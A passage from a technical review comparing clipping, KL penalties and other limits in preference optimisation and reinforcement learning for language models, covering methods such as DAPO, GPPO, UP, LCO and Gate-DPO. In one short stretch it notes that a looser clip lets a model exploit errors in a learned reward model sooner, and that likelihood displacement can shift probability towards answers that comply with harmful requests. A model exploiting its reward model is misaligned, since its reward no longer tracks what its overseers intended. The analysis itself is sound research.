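
Liu and colleagues also removed parts of P²O one at a time, again with GPT-2 on HH-RLHF. The values are approximate.

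| Version | Accuracy | KL per token |
|---|---|---|
| Full P²O | 0.56 | 0.79 |
| Without the KL penalty | 0.59 | 0.92 |
| Without the clip | 0.48 | 61 |

The accuracy differences are too small to rank the versions with confidence, and the full method did slightly worse than the version without the KL penalty. But the jump in KL divergence is far too large to be noise, and Liu and colleagues conclude that the clip is the essential stabiliser. It is essential to P²O, but plain DPO has no clip either, and its KL divergence on the same model and dataset was only 1.13. The likely cause of the jump is the ratio weighting that P²O adds to DPO, which creates a feedback loop. The ablation therefore shows that the clip contains a problem P²O created, not that DPO needs a clip.

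All the runs, including the one that reached 61, used AdamW with the gradient norm clipped to 1.0. Gradient-norm clipping therefore did not prevent the collapse, which fits the earlier point that under Adam it limits the effect of unusual batches but not the total distance a model moves.

Loosening the limit by raising ε from 0.05 to 0.30 steadily increased both the implicit-reward gap and the KL divergence, as expected. Accuracy peaked near ε = 0.15 but fell only slightly on either side. Changing β between 0.05 and 0.5 left accuracy between 0.54 and 0.56. Raising the KL weight from 0 to 0.1 cut the KL divergence from about 1.0 to 0.3 with almost no effect on accuracy, so the penalty seems to be the more dependable control on drift in these runs.

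The number of steps per snapshot mattered most. Accuracy was 0.51 with one step and 0.56 with three, a difference within the sampling error. With five steps, accuracy collapsed and the KL divergence rose above 60, as it had without the clip, even though the theoretical optimum was 6.7 steps. Liu and colleagues suggest that the ratios drifted out of range and that the clip then masked the gradients. But masked gradients would slow the drift, and the KL divergence could reach 60 only if the policy kept updating. A more plausible cause is the gradient that remains after clipping, at 1.15 times DPO's factor, combined with the parameters that pairs share.

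## The case for loosening the clip

Critics of PPO's clip argue that it discards gradients containing useful information, mostly about improbable tokens. Nearly all their evidence comes from problems where a program checks a mathematical answer or runs tests on code, not from training on comparisons between responses.

Most of these experiments start from GRPO, a version of PPO that keeps PPO's clip and has the model write a group of responses to each prompt. Every token in a response gets the same advantage, which is the response's reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation.

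### Why improbable tokens have less room

The clip limits the ratio of a token's new probability to its old one, so a token that starts with a low probability has less room to rise. With ε = 0.2 and a positive advantage, a token at probability 0.01 loses its upward gradient at 0.012. For a token at 0.9, the limit would be 1.08, which is above the maximum probability of 1, so the clip never stops training from raising that token to 0.999. In log-odds, the first token can gain 0.18 nats before the clip applies, while the second gains 4.7 nats by reaching 0.999. *DAPO* (2025), a paper on an open training system from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, uses these two starting probabilities to argue that the clip limits exploration while letting likely tokens become even more likely.

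If the improbable token rises exactly to its limit in every round, its probability after n snapshots is 0.01 × 1.2ⁿ, and it needs about 25 snapshots to reach 0.9. With ε = 0.28 it needs about 19. In real training, a single step can raise the probability well past 0.012, but the token may also gain nothing in a round, since the model has to sample it first. At a probability of 0.01, even if 16 responses all reach the point where the token could appear, the chance that at least one contains it is only 15%. Sampling may therefore delay the token more than the clip does.

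A fixed ratio is also a poor measure of how much a distribution has changed. If the other tokens shrink in proportion, raising a token's probability from 0.01 to 0.012 moves the model about 0.0002 nats from its snapshot in KL divergence. Raising one by the same ratio from 0.5 to 0.6 moves it about 0.02 nats, over a hundred times as far. If the clip is meant to keep the model near its snapshot, the same ratio limit for both is hard to justify.

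The practical worry is entropy collapse. In the early runs that *DAPO* reports, the model's entropy fell quickly and its responses to some prompts became nearly identical. When all the responses in a group get the same reward, every advantage is zero and the prompt contributes nothing to training. The tokens that hit the upper limit had an average probability below 0.2. This is consistent with the explanation that the clip contributes to the collapse by holding back unlikely tokens, but it does not show that raising their probabilities further would have helped.

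### Wider limits

DAPO's Clip-Higher raises the upper limit on the probability ratio from 1.2 to 1.28. DAPO keeps the lower limit at 0.8 because loosening it would let training push improbable tokens to zero, which also narrows what the model can sample. The ratio still has fixed limits, and the token at 0.01 now loses its gradient when its probability rises past 0.0128.

The team trained a 32-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems with checkable answers and tested it on AIME 2024, a set of 30 competition problems. They added their changes one at a time, and accuracy rose from 30% to 50%. Clip-Higher raised it from 36% to 38%, while a change in how the system selects prompts added 8 points. Each contribution may depend on the order in which the team added the changes.

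A later comparison found better results with the higher limit. *CE-GPPO* (2025) trained models of 1.5 and 7 billion parameters with GRPO, with and without Clip-Higher, again on mathematics with checkable answers. On AIME 2024, the higher limit raised the smaller model's accuracy from 33.4% to 40.0% and the larger one's from 55.3% to 59.7%.

Yang, Dou and colleagues (2025), in *DCPO*, make the limit depend on the token's probability. With q for the probability under the snapshot and ρ for the ratio, so that the new probability is ρq, they require

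|ρ − 1| · ρq ≤ ε

Solving for the largest allowed ratio gives

ρ ≤ ½ + ½ · √(1 + 4ε/q)

At ε = 0.2, a token with probability 0.01 can rise to five times that in one round, and a token at 0.5 can rise by about 31%. A token that reached its limit every round would go from 0.01 to 0.9 in 8 rounds instead of 25. The rule also loosens the lower limit, so any token below 0.8 can lose up to half its probability. Yang and colleagues also cap the ratio at 10, which at this ε affects only tokens below about 0.002.

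The DCPO paper compares DCPO with GRPO and DAPO on four models, using mathematics problems with checkable answers. With 32 answers sampled per problem, DCPO's average over three competition benchmarks was 0.8 to 7.7 points higher than GRPO's. Its differences from DAPO on the four models were +0.4, −0.4, +2.8 and +0.1 points. DCPO also changes how it computes advantages and averages the loss, so these differences may not come from the clip.

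DCPO clipped roughly a tenth as many tokens as DAPO. If the gradients that DAPO discards were very valuable, keeping most of them would probably have made a larger difference than this.

### Keeping the gradient of clipped tokens

A wider limit still removes the gradient of any token beyond it. Gradient-preserving clipping, or GPPO, keeps that gradient at a fixed strength. Su, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Klear-Reasoner*, implement it with a stop-gradient, an operation that makes the software treat a quantity as a constant when it differentiates. When a token with a positive advantage passes the upper limit, its term in the objective becomes

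(1 + ε) · ρ/sg(ρ) · A

where sg marks the stop-gradient. The fraction ρ/sg(ρ) always equals 1, so the term has the same value as in PPO. Its gradient is (1 + ε)A · ∇log π, where PPO's is zero.

CISPO, which MiniMax introduced with its M1 model, multiplies A · ∇log π by the clipped ratio for every token, whatever the sign of the advantage. *UP* (Fan, Liu and colleagues, 2026), short for Unbounded Positive Asymmetric Optimization, goes further for tokens with positive advantages. It replaces the ratio to the snapshot with π/sg(π), which gives these tokens the gradient A · ∇log π however far their probabilities have moved. Tokens with negative advantages keep the ordinary clip.

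The table shows the factor that multiplies A · ∇log π under each method, with both limits set by ε = 0.2.

| Advantage | Ratio to the snapshot | PPO | GPPO | CISPO | UP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 1.5 | 0 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1 |
| Positive | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 1 |
| Negative | 0.5 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0 |
| Negative | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.2 | 1.5 |

GPPO and CISPO treat a token identically once it has passed the limit in the direction its advantage favours. They differ only when a token has moved in the opposite direction, in which case CISPO clips the factor and GPPO, like PPO, does not. All three alternatives limit the size of each update from a token whose probability has already risen, but none limits how far repeated updates can raise that probability. UP still limits how far a token's probability can move, but only for tokens it is pushing down.

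Su and colleagues trained on mathematics problems with checkable answers and compared GPPO with CISPO and GRPO with Clip-Higher. Their curves show GPPO ahead of both on AIME 2024 and on LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark, and all three runs were stable. They give no final scores for this comparison.

*CE-GPPO* reports scores for a version that weights the two kinds of restored gradient separately, because they affect entropy in opposite ways. Raising an improbable token spreads the distribution out, while lowering one concentrates it on the tokens that were already likely. Plain clipping discards both kinds, so entropy can collapse or explode depending on which loss dominates. The best version restored the upward gradients in full and the downward ones at 0.75 strength. With the 7-billion-parameter model, it scored 66.0% on AIME 2024, compared with 59.7% for Clip-Higher. A weight of 0.5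 on the downward gradients gave 62.3%, so much of the gain depended on choosing the weight well.

The most direct test of UP compares it with DAPO on a 14-billion-parameter model, again on mathematics problems with checkable answers. UP's best average accuracy on AIME 2024 during training was 51.2%, compared with 47.7% for DAPO. Choosing each method's best point by its accuracy on the test problems inflates both scores, probably by a similar amount. Fan and colleagues found gains of about 3 points in two further tests with checkable answers, one on a larger model and one on geometry problems with diagrams.

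They also trained an 8-billion-parameter model with each of twelve methods and averaged accuracy over five mathematics benchmarks. UP scored 61.3%, compared with 60.2% for GSPO (which clips whole responses), 59.4% for CISPO and 55.8% for GRPO. The results table has no error bars, and one of the benchmarks, AMC23, has only 40 problems. UP solved five more of them than GRPO, which accounts for almost half of its lead over GRPO in the average.

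### What happens without any limit

Defenders of the clip reply that it exists to prevent collapse. The best evidence comes from UP's own ablations, in which Fan and colleagues removed DAPO's upper limit but kept the ordinary ratio. Training looked normal at first but became unstable after 80 steps, and the gradient norm reached about 10¹³.

The ratio explains much of the collapse. Without an upper limit, a token whose probability rises from 0.01 to 0.5 has its gradient multiplied by 50, so each increase strengthens the next update, the same kind of feedback loop as in P²O. UP fixes the multiplier at 1 and GPPO fixes it at 1 + ε, which breaks the loop while keeping the gradient. The collapse is therefore a good argument against an unlimited ratio but a weak one against restoring clipped gradients at a bounded strength.

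When Fan and colleagues applied UP's constant multiplier to negative advantages as well as positive ones, training collapsed within 25 steps, probably because log π has no lower bound. In ordinary PPO, the multiplier ρ shrinks along with the token's probability, so updates that lower the probability weaken even before the clip applies. A constant multiplier keeps those updates at full strength as the probability approaches zero.

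GPPO also restores downward gradients with a constant multiplier, and Su and colleagues still reported stable training. Their runs differed in model, data and batch size, so the comparison does not show how much downward gradient is safe. Weakening these gradients, as *CE-GPPO* does, is a sensible precaution.

These ablations also used mathematics with checkable answers, and each tested only one set of training settings. Collapse depends on the number and size of the steps a developer takes per snapshot, so 80 steps is not a general threshold. Still, the results make it hard to argue that developers can simply remove the clip from an objective that reuses its samples.

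### An objection to the shape of the objective

*Stabilizing Policy Optimization via Logits Convexity* (2026) criticizes the clipped objective itself, wherever the limits are set. A loss is convex in the logits if it never curves downwards in any direction the logits can change. The usual supervised loss, −log π for the correct token, has this property. Its slope with respect to that token's logit is −(1 − π), which shrinks steadily towards zero as the token becomes more likely.

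PPO's loss lacks the property, as a vocabulary of two tokens shows. For a token with a negative advantage, the loss inside the clip range is |A| · π/π_old, and its slope with respect to the logit is

(|A|/π_old) · π(1 − π)

Suppose the token starts at a probability of 0.9. The product π(1 − π) is 0.09 there and 0.20 at 0.72, where the clip applies. The gradient therefore more than doubles as training lowers the token's probability, then drops to zero. Without the clip, it would keep growing until the probability reached 0.5, then shrink.

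The paper proves that if a loss is convex in the logits, a small step against its gradient does not move the parameters away from nearby good ones. The proof assumes that the logits change almost linearly with the parameters over the distance in question. This may hold within one round but is less plausible over a long run.

The argument explains why PPO's gradients can grow while its loss falls, but it does not show that the gradients must become dangerous. In the two-token example, the slope never exceeds 0.28|A|. The paper's empirical evidence is a PPO run whose gradients began to oscillate after about 6,000 steps and whose accuracy then fell. For positive advantages, UP passes the convexity test because its loss amounts to the supervised loss multiplied by a positive number.

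The proposed replacement, Logits Convex Optimization (LCO), gives each round a finite target. If λ is the weight of a KL penalty towards the snapshot, the best policy for the round has logits

z* = z_old + A/λ

LCO trains the model to match this target. One version minimises the squared difference between the logits, and another uses a log-cosh loss, which is less sensitive to outliers. A third minimises the KL divergence from the target distribution to the model's. All three are convex in the logits, and their gradients shrink to zero as the model reaches the target.

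With λ = 1, the default, a token with probability 0.01 and an advantage of 2 has a target of 0.07 if the other tokens' advantages are zero. This is far above PPO's 0.012, but it is still a limit. The target changes whenever the snapshot does, so LCO limits the target in each round but not the total change over a run.

In the main experiments, a DPO-trained model supplies an advantage for every token in the vocabulary. For mathematics, that model was trained on pairs labelled by whether the answer was correct, so the training signal was checkable. On MATH500, a set of 500 problems, the KL version of LCO scored 60.8% with a 3-billion-parameter model, compared with 55.4% for PPO. With a 4-billion-parameter model, it scored 73.2%, compared with 67.8% for PPO.

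These gains could come from the extra information about unsampled tokens. A further test on smaller models therefore restricted LCO to the advantage of the sampled token, with rewards from a program that checks answers. The KL version still beat GRPO on MATH500, by 1.5 points with one model and 5.2 with the other. The smaller gain is within the variation between seeds.

### Preference rewards

The earliest evidence against the clip came from 2024 experiments with preference rewards, in which Ahmadian and colleagues found that it made little difference. They favoured REINFORCE, a much older method that uses A · ∇log π without scaling it. In its basic form, REINFORCE takes one step on a batch of fresh responses and then discards them, so a clip would have no effect. Their result is therefore consistent with the collapse that Fan and colleagues saw, because the problem arises when a developer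 reuses responses without limiting the updates.

The LCO experiments include a more recent comparison on preference rewards. The table gives length-controlled win rates (in per cent) on AlpacaEval 2 and average scores on QA-Feedback, where separate reward models rate the relevance, factuality and completeness of answers. In both cases, the reward came from a model trained with DPO on preference data.

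| Method | AlpacaEval 2, Qwen 3 4B | AlpacaEval 2, Llama 3.2 3B | AlpacaEval 2, Mistral 3 3B | QA-Feedback, Llama 3.2 3B | QA-Feedback, Mistral 3 3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| REINFORCE | 27.2 | 22.7 | 23.1 | 0.473 | 0.527 |
| PPO | 27.2 | 25.8 | 26.4 | 0.503 | 0.525 |
| GRPO | 26.4 | 24.7 | 27.8 | 0.522 | 0.520 |
| DAPO | 25.2 | 24.8 | 26.7 | 0.525 | 0.522 |
| LCO, log-cosh version | 31.9 | 26.8 | 27.4 | 0.580 | 0.537 |
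| LCO, KL version | 32.9 | 25.6 | 27.1 | 0.607 | 0.581 |

REINFORCE matched PPO in two of the five columns and trailed it in the other three, by about 3 points in the two AlpacaEval columns. This is less encouraging than the 2024 result, but PPO also trains a separate model to estimate advantages, which could explain its lead as easily as the clip could.

LCO's gains on preference rewards are uneven. The KL version beat PPO by 5.7 points on AlpacaEval with Qwen, but the two were within a point of each other with Llama and Mistral. Its lead on QA-Feedback was more consistent. The test that restricted LCO to sampled tokens covered only mathematics, so its advantage on preference tasks may come from richer feedback rather than convexity.

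Looser limits may also help less with preferences than with verified answers. When a program has verified an answer, an unlikely token that led to it should probably become much more likely. When a learned reward model gives an unusual response a high score, the score may be an error of the kind Huang and colleagues describe, and a looser clip lets the model being trained exploit it sooner. *DAPO* distinguishes the two settings. It rewards correct answers directly because models tend to exploit learned reward models, and it drops the KL penalty because a reasoning model has to move far from where it started, whereas preference training tries to keep the model close.

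In the table, DAPO never beats GRPO by more than 0.1 points on AlpacaEval or 0.003 on QA-Feedback, and it scores more than a point lower with two of the three AlpacaEval models. The gains DAPO showed on mathematics do not appear here, but this is only indirect evidence about the clip because DAPO differs from GRPO in more than its upper limit.

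## Do the limits prevent extreme probabilities?

The limits described so far act on a difference between two responses, the size of a step, or a raw score. None of them fixes the probability of a particular response. Suppose a model can give only three responses to a prompt, and training might end in either of two ways.

| Response | Before training | Outcome A | Outcome B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.396 |
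| Rejected | 0.2 | 0.001 | 0.004 |
| Other | 0.6 | 0.899 | 0.6 |

In both outcomes the chosen response is about 100 times as likely as the rejected one, so the margin is 4.6 nats. This is below IPO's target of 5 nats at β = 0.1, and the predicted preference is only 0.61. Outcome B is what a developer would hope for. In outcome A, the chosen response is half as likely as before, and a third response, which was not in any comparison, has gained the probability that the other two lost.

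DPO and IPO give the two outcomes the same loss, because both losses depend only on the margin. The KL divergence from the reference model is also similar for both, at 0.29 nats for A and 0.25 for B. Even if the other response had all the probability, the divergence would be only 0.51 nats, because the reference model already gave that response most of the probability.

The remaining limits also permit outcome A. A soft cap of 30 allows odds far larger than those in this outcome. PPO's clip at ε = 0.2 would let the rejected response fall from 0.2 to 0.001 in 24 rounds. Bounded-DPO's lower bound would let the chosen response fall to about half its original probability, which is almost exactly how far it falls in outcome A.

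### Where the lost probability goes

Outcome A is a case of likelihood displacement. *Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization* (Luo, Deng and colleagues, 2026) credits that term to Razin and colleagues (2024) and treats it as another name for the squeezing effect, which Ren and Sutherland described in 2024. It helps to distinguish the two, because displacement is the fall in the chosen response's probability, while squeezing is the mechanism that concentrates probability on whatever was already most likely under the model.

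Squeezing follows from the softmax gradient. Suppose that each response has its own logit, and that training takes a small step of size s to lower log p_l, the log-probability of the rejected response. The rejected response's logit then falls by s(1 − p_l), and the logit of every other response j rises by s·p_j. The likeliest response gets the largest rise. Since the probabilities must still sum to 1, a response gains only if its logit rises by more than the probability-weighted average change, and its log-probability changes by

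s · (p_j − Q), where Q = Σ_k p_k² − p_l

When the rejected response is likely, Q is small or negative, so the other responses tend to gain probability. When it is already unlikely, Q is close to the sum of the squared probabilities, and only responses with a probability above that sum gain. The table applies the formula to three starting points.

| Chosen, rejected, other | Q | Change in log-probability: chosen | Rejected | Other |
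|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2, 0.6, 0.2 | −0.16 | +0.36s | −0.24s | +0.36s |
| 0.2, 0.2, 0.6 | 0.24 | −0.04s | −1.04s | +0.36s |
| 0.1, 0.001, 0.899 | 0.82 | −0.72s | −1.82s | +0.08s |

In the last row, the rejected response has almost no probability left to lose, so about 98% of the probability the other response gains comes from the chosen one. Luo and colleagues reproduced the effect with a three-class classifier. They first trained it to favour class 0, then trained it to lower the probability of class 1. The probability of class 2 also fell, although the training didn't target it, and only that of class 0 rose.

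This is only half of a DPO step, because the other half pushes the chosen response up. If both responses sat in one softmax with separate logits, the effects on the remaining logits would cancel. The chosen logit would rise by s, the rejected logit would fall by s, and the chosen response would always become more probable. This doesn't hold for a language model, for two reasons. After the first token where the responses differ, their tokens follow different contexts, so nothing in the rejected response's contexts offsets the downward push. The contexts also share parameters, so a push in one changes the probabilities in others.

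Jian, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Stable Preference Optimization for LLMs*, derive a condition that allows for shared parameters. Write g_w and g_l for the gradients of the two responses' log-probabilities with respect to the parameters. One small DPO step changes the chosen response's log-probability in proportion to

‖g_w‖² − g_w · g_l

The chosen response loses probability when its gradient, g_w, points in a similar direction to the rejected response's gradient, g_l, and g_l is sufficiently longer. For example, if g_l is twice as long as g_w, this happens whenever the angle between them is less than 60 degrees. The margin grows either way, in proportion to ‖g_w − g_l‖².

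Both parts of the condition can plausibly hold in practice. Preference pairs often contain near-duplicates, such as two answers that differ only in whether they call Dan "the protagonist". The rejected gradient also tends to grow as training proceeds, because the gradient of a token's log-probability with respect to its own logit is 1 − p, which is 0.1 for a token with probability 0.9 and 0.99 for a token with probability 0.01.

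Jian and colleagues tracked these quantities in a Qwen2.5 model with half a billion parameters. The chosen response's probability rose slowly and then fell, and the expression above changed from positive to negative. In a second test, they asked the model for 11 × 12 and sampled 500 answers. They then trained it to prefer five correct answers over five incorrect ones, leaving out the model's most likely answer. The correct answers became more likely and the incorrect ones less likely, but the omitted answer also became more likely, so squeezing can happen without displacement.

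### What happens in larger models

In *3D-Properties*, Yan, Miao and colleagues (2025) describe three symptoms of DPO training: the rejected response's probability drops drastically, training degrades into merely suppressing that response, and probability disperses to responses outside the dataset. Their explanation starts from the gradient of the loss with respect to each response's probability. As the rejected response's probability approaches zero, its gradient goes to infinity while the chosen response's gradient vanishes.

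Much of this contrast comes from the choice of variable. The slopes with respect to the two responses' log-probabilities are equal and opposite at every point, and both shrink as the margin grows. Yan and colleagues acknowledge in an appendix that the token-level gradients have the same scale. They also argue that separate reward models avoid the problem because the gradients for the two rewards are balanced, but DPO's gradients for its two implicit rewards are balanced in the same way. A better explanation for why reward models avoid it is that their scores don't have to sum to a fixed total, so lowering one response's score need not raise another's.

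The experiments are more informative than the derivation. In a toy version with four prompts and ten responses, the chosen and rejected responses each started at a probability of 0.12. The chosen responses' probabilities rose at first, then fell as probability moved to two responses that never appeared in the data. But Yan and colleagues designed the toy model to exaggerate the effect, and trained it on these few pairs for 2,000 epochs, whereas developers commonly run DPO for one.

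They then trained Baichuan2 models with 13 and 33 billion parameters for one epoch on mathematics problems, varying where the responses came from. The table gives results for the smaller model. Changes are in nats per token, and accuracy is the percentage of 2,000 test problems on which GPT-4 gave the model full marks. The untrained model scored 6.0%.

| Chosen response from | Rejected response from | Change in chosen | Change in rejected | Accuracy |
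|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baichuan2 | Baichuan2 | −0.050 | −0.059 | 7.9 |
| Dataset solution | Baichuan2 | +0.051 | −0.306 | 4.8 |
| Baichuan2 | Qwen | +0.068 | −0.174 | 4.3 |
| Dataset solution | Qwen | +0.085 | −0.116 | 3.2 |

Displacement, where the chosen response becomes less likely, occurred only when both responses came from Baichuan2. The drop amounts to about 10 nats over a 200-token solution. This was also the only version that beat the untrained model, while the three that made the chosen response more likely all did worse than no training. With the 33-billion-parameter model, the chosen response again became less likely only when both responses came from Baichuan2, though the drop was much smaller. That version again had the highest accuracy, at 29.9% compared with 25.7% before training.

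A fall in the chosen response's probability is therefore a poor measure of damage by itself. When a model already writes many acceptable solutions, the probability one loses may go to others that are just as good. Yan and colleagues point instead to the rejected response, whose probability fell most slowly in the first version. That version was also the most accurate, but the explanation doesn't fit the ranking of the other three, because the version with the steepest fall had the second-best accuracy.

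*Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization* (2026) offers another explanation of why models can improve while chosen responses become less likely. A small set of outlier tokens accounts for a significant portion of the change in a response's likelihood, so that likelihood can fall a lot while most of the tokens keep roughly their old probabilities. The average change per token can look harmless despite extreme changes in a few next-token distributions.

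### Discounting the rejected response

If the downward push causes the squeezing, weakening it is an obvious remedy. Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *DPO-Shift*, multiply the rejected response's implicit reward by a factor f between 0 and 1. With h for the implicit reward, the loss on a pair becomes

−log σ(h_w − f·h_l)

In the three-response example, DPO gives outcomes A and B the same loss. DPO-Shift with f = 0.8 gives B the lower loss, because the quantity inside the sigmoid is 3.5β for A and 3.8β for B. But A still has a lower loss than the starting point for any f above about 0.13, so DPO-Shift reduces the incentive for displacement without ruling it out. It also doesn't add a stopping point. With f = 0.5 and β = 0.1, if the chosen response's probability doesn't change, the rejected response's log-probability has to fall by 92 nats to bring the sigmoid to 0.99, twice as far as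 under DPO.

Yang and colleagues compare one step of DPO-Shift with one step of DPO. The difference in the chosen response's log-probability is proportional to (1 − f) times g_w · g_l, the same product of gradients as in Jian and colleagues' condition. Discounting therefore helps the chosen response when the two gradients point in similar directions. On the UltraFeedback test set, the gradients did so for 71.4% of pairs, measured with an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model that had not yet had preference training.

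The drawback is weaker separation between the two responses. A matching formula gives the effect on a smoothed measure of how often the margin is positive, which was negative for 81.7% of pairs. A smaller f increases both the benefit and the drawback, so Yang and colleagues recommend values close to 1. Both formulas describe a single step from the same model and don't predict the result of a full training run.

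Yan and colleagues had tried nearly the same change, which they called Flex-DPO, with β = 0.1 for the chosen response and 0.08 for the rejected one, equivalent to f = 0.8. With Flex-DPO, the 33-billion-parameter model scored 30.1% on the mathematics problems, compared with 29.9% for DPO and 30.0% for IPO, differences too small to distinguish with 2,000 problems. On writing Chinese poems to strict formal rules, performance peaked when the rejected response's β was near 0.08 and declined when they weakened the downward push further.

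A constant discount applies equally to a rejected response that the model still likes and to one that it has already abandoned. Mouiche and Bahi (2026), in *Gradient-Gated DPO*, make the discount depend on the rejected response's current probability. Their method, Gate-DPO, replaces f with a gate

g = σ(50 · (s − s₀))

One version sets s to the geometric mean of the rejected response's token probabilities, with a threshold s₀ of 0.10. When s is 0.15, the gate is 0.92 and training is close to ordinary DPO. When s is 0.05, the gate is 0.08 and most of the downward push disappears. The other version sets s to the 10th percentile of the token probabilities, with a threshold of 0.005, so a few very improbable tokens can trigger the gate even when the average probability is not low.

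The gate also keeps the upward push on the chosen response strong for longer. Discounting a large negative h_l makes the quantity inside the sigmoid smaller, so the loss flattens later. But the gate never falls below 0.7% in the first version or 44% in the second, so training can still lower the probability of an improbable rejected response, though more slowly.

Mouiche and Bahi compared the methods on Pythia-410M, a small open language model, using 5,000 pairs from Anthropic's dialogue data. The table gives changes, in nats, relative to the model before preference training. "Unrelated" responses are neither the chosen nor the rejected one.

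| Method | Margin | Chosen | Unrelated |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 14.5 | −11.9 | −27.6 |
| DPO-Shift | 14.8 | −10.6 | −25.1 |
| IPO | 8.5 | −1.0 | −7.8 |
| Cal-DPO | 7.8 | +1.0 | −3.0 |
| Gate-DPO, geometric mean | 8.5 | +1.2 | −1.4 |
| Gate-DPO, 10th percentile | 8.9 | +1.3 | −3.9 |

Under DPO, the chosen responses became about 150,000 times less likely, while the log-probability of the model's most likely response rose by 5.9 nats. This matches the squeezing effect expected from the softmax gradient. IPO and the first version of Gate-DPO reached the same margin, but IPO slightly lowered the probability of the chosen responses and suppressed unrelated ones more than five times as much as Gate-DPO did. IPO's finite target removed most of the displacement in this experiment because it stopped widening the margin early, but it didn't control where the probability went.

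Cal-DPO sets a fixed target for the implicit reward itself, whereas IPO sets one only for the difference between two rewards. Cal-DPO's target was enough to make the chosen response's probability rise slightly instead of falling, without any gate. DPO-Shift barely helped, which conflicts with Yang and colleagues' claim that it largely mitigates displacement in models with 7 and 8 billion parameters. The two findings could both be right, since DPO-Shift is almost the same as DPO when its factor is close to 1, and the models differ greatly in size.

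Mouiche and Bahi report that gating also reduced squeezing in three other models, two of them with 7 billion parameters. The threshold has to be chosen with some care. In one variant with extra supervised fine-tuning and a threshold of 0.03, the gate barely activated on Pythia-410M, and the log-probability of the chosen responses still fell by 5.4 nats.

Another way to stop the push is to penalize low token probabilities. *SLIME* (2026) adds a penalty for each token in the rejected response that is near zero for ordinary tokens and grows sharply for very improbable ones. A separate term rewards a higher probability for the chosen response. The two terms act directly on the probabilities of both responses and don't rely on the margin to move them in the right directions.

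### Keeping the total, or flattening the step

*Normalized Rewards* keeps the rejected response's term unchanged and adds a regulariser that holds the combined probability of the two responses near its level in the reference model. In the three-response example, the combined probability starts at 0.4, stays there in outcome B and falls to 0.101 in outcome A. If the combined probability stays fixed, any probability the rejected response loses must go to the chosen response. The regulariser therefore prevents displacement but does not bound the margin, because the rejected response's probability can still fall to almost zero.

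In practice, the method uses length-normalised probabilities, roughly the typical probability per token, because the raw probability of a long text is too small to be useful. When the total has fallen, the regulariser mostly raises the least likely tokens, which include the outliers. *Normalized Rewards* reports that this reduces the displacement of chosen responses, especially of their outlier tokens. With Llama 3.1 8B, scores rose by more than 20% in relative terms on AlpacaEval 2, and by more than 9% on general benchmarks.

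Luo and colleagues keep the DPO loss but change where the optimiser computes its gradient. Sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM) first moves the parameters a small distance in the direction that raises the loss fastest, computes the gradient there, and uses that gradient to update the original parameters. Their version, logits-SAM, limits the first step to the output layer, which produces the token logits. It adds 2 to 3% to training time, while ordinary SAM nearly doubles it.

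Their analysis follows the residual, the difference between the model's distribution and the label. A downward push of size s multiplies the residual's component in a direction of curvature λ by 1 + sλ, so the residual grows fastest where the loss curves most. With SAM, the factor becomes

1 + s(λ − rλ²)

where r depends on how far SAM moves the parameters. The correction is largest in the steepest directions, which is where squeezing is fastest. In runs with GPT-2 and with a Pythia model of 2.8 billion parameters, SAM raised the chosen responses, slowed the fall of the rejected ones and stopped the likeliest response from growing. This is good evidence that it acts on the mechanism, but SAM slows the growth of the residual without setting a bound on any probability.

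Logits-SAM also modestly improved the output. With the same Pythia model on dialogue, GPT-5-mini preferred the DPO model's answers to the human-preferred ones 56.4% of the time. With logits-SAM, this win rate rose to 60.5%. On summaries it rose from 34.8% to 36.6%. The logits-SAM figures come from the best of three distances. With one of the others, the win rate on summaries was 29.9%, below plain DPO.

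Displacement could matter most for refusals. If the chosen and rejected responses to a harmful request are two differently worded refusals, the probability they lose might go to an answer that complies. Luo and colleagues cite Razin and colleagues for the finding that displacement can lower refusal rates, and they tested Gemma 2B in the same setting. On the test prompts, the refusal rate fell from 72.3% to 70.8% after DPO, while DPO with logits-SAM reached 75.4%. These percentages are consistent with a test set of 65 prompts. If so, the model refused one fewer prompt after DPO than before, and DPO with logits-SAM led to three more refusals than DPO alone.

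Filtering the data raised the refusal rate more. CHES, a method from Razin and colleagues, discards the pairs most likely to cause displacement. With half the pairs removed, the refusal rate was 78.5%, and adding logits-SAM raised it to 87.7%. This fits the gradient condition, since pairs with very similar responses cause displacement and neither a cap nor a clip removes them.

### A clip that rarely applies

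A clip can also fail because the ratios it should limit never reach the boundary. Wang, Liang and colleagues (2025) found in *GRPO-Guard* that the upper limit had no effect in image models. With P²O, by contrast, the clip was active, but training still collapsed when each batch was heavily reused.

These models turn noise into an image over several steps. At each step the model draws a slightly cleaner version from a normal distribution around its predicted mean. Flow-GRPO, a version of GRPO for such models, clips the ratio of that draw's probability density under the current model to its density under the snapshot. If the two models' means are d standard deviations apart, the average log ratio is −d²/2, so it is negative whenever the model has changed.

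The average log ratio over a snapshot's own samples is minus the KL divergence in any model, so this bias also occurs in language models, although Wang and colleagues present it as a difference from them. The bias disables the upper limit only if it is large compared with the spread of the ratios. Their measurements are therefore more persuasive than the formula. Under Flow-GRPO, no samples exceeded the upper limit, while many fell below the lower limit at the last step. So samples with positive advantages kept their full gradients, however far training had already pushed them.

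GRPO-Guard shifts the log ratios to average zero, rescales them so one clip range suits every step, and evens out the gradients across steps. Wang and colleagues compared image quality at nearly equal training rewards. The table shows the average of three separate quality scores, scaled so that the model before reinforcement learning scores 1.

| Training reward | Image model | Original clip | GRPO-Guard |
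|---|---|---|---|
| Following instructions | Stable Diffusion 3.5 | 0.84 | 0.89 |
| Rendering text | Stable Diffusion 3.5 | 0.88 | 0.99 |
| Human preference (PickScore) | Stable Diffusion 3.5 | 1.16 | 1.20 |
| Following instructions | Flux | 0.88 | 1.02 |
| Rendering text | Flux | 0.96 | 1.02 |

Correcting the average alone prevented much of the decline in quality on the text-rendering task, so the broken clip was probably one cause of the decline. But PickScore is the only training reward here that comes from human preferences, and quality scores rose under it with either clip. Wang and colleagues argue that those scores don't reflect the damage, because the original method produced distorted bodies and nearly identical faces from different random seeds. The example is strong evidence that a clip can stop working without being noticed, but weaker evidence of how much harm this does in preference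 training.

### Which limit controls which extreme

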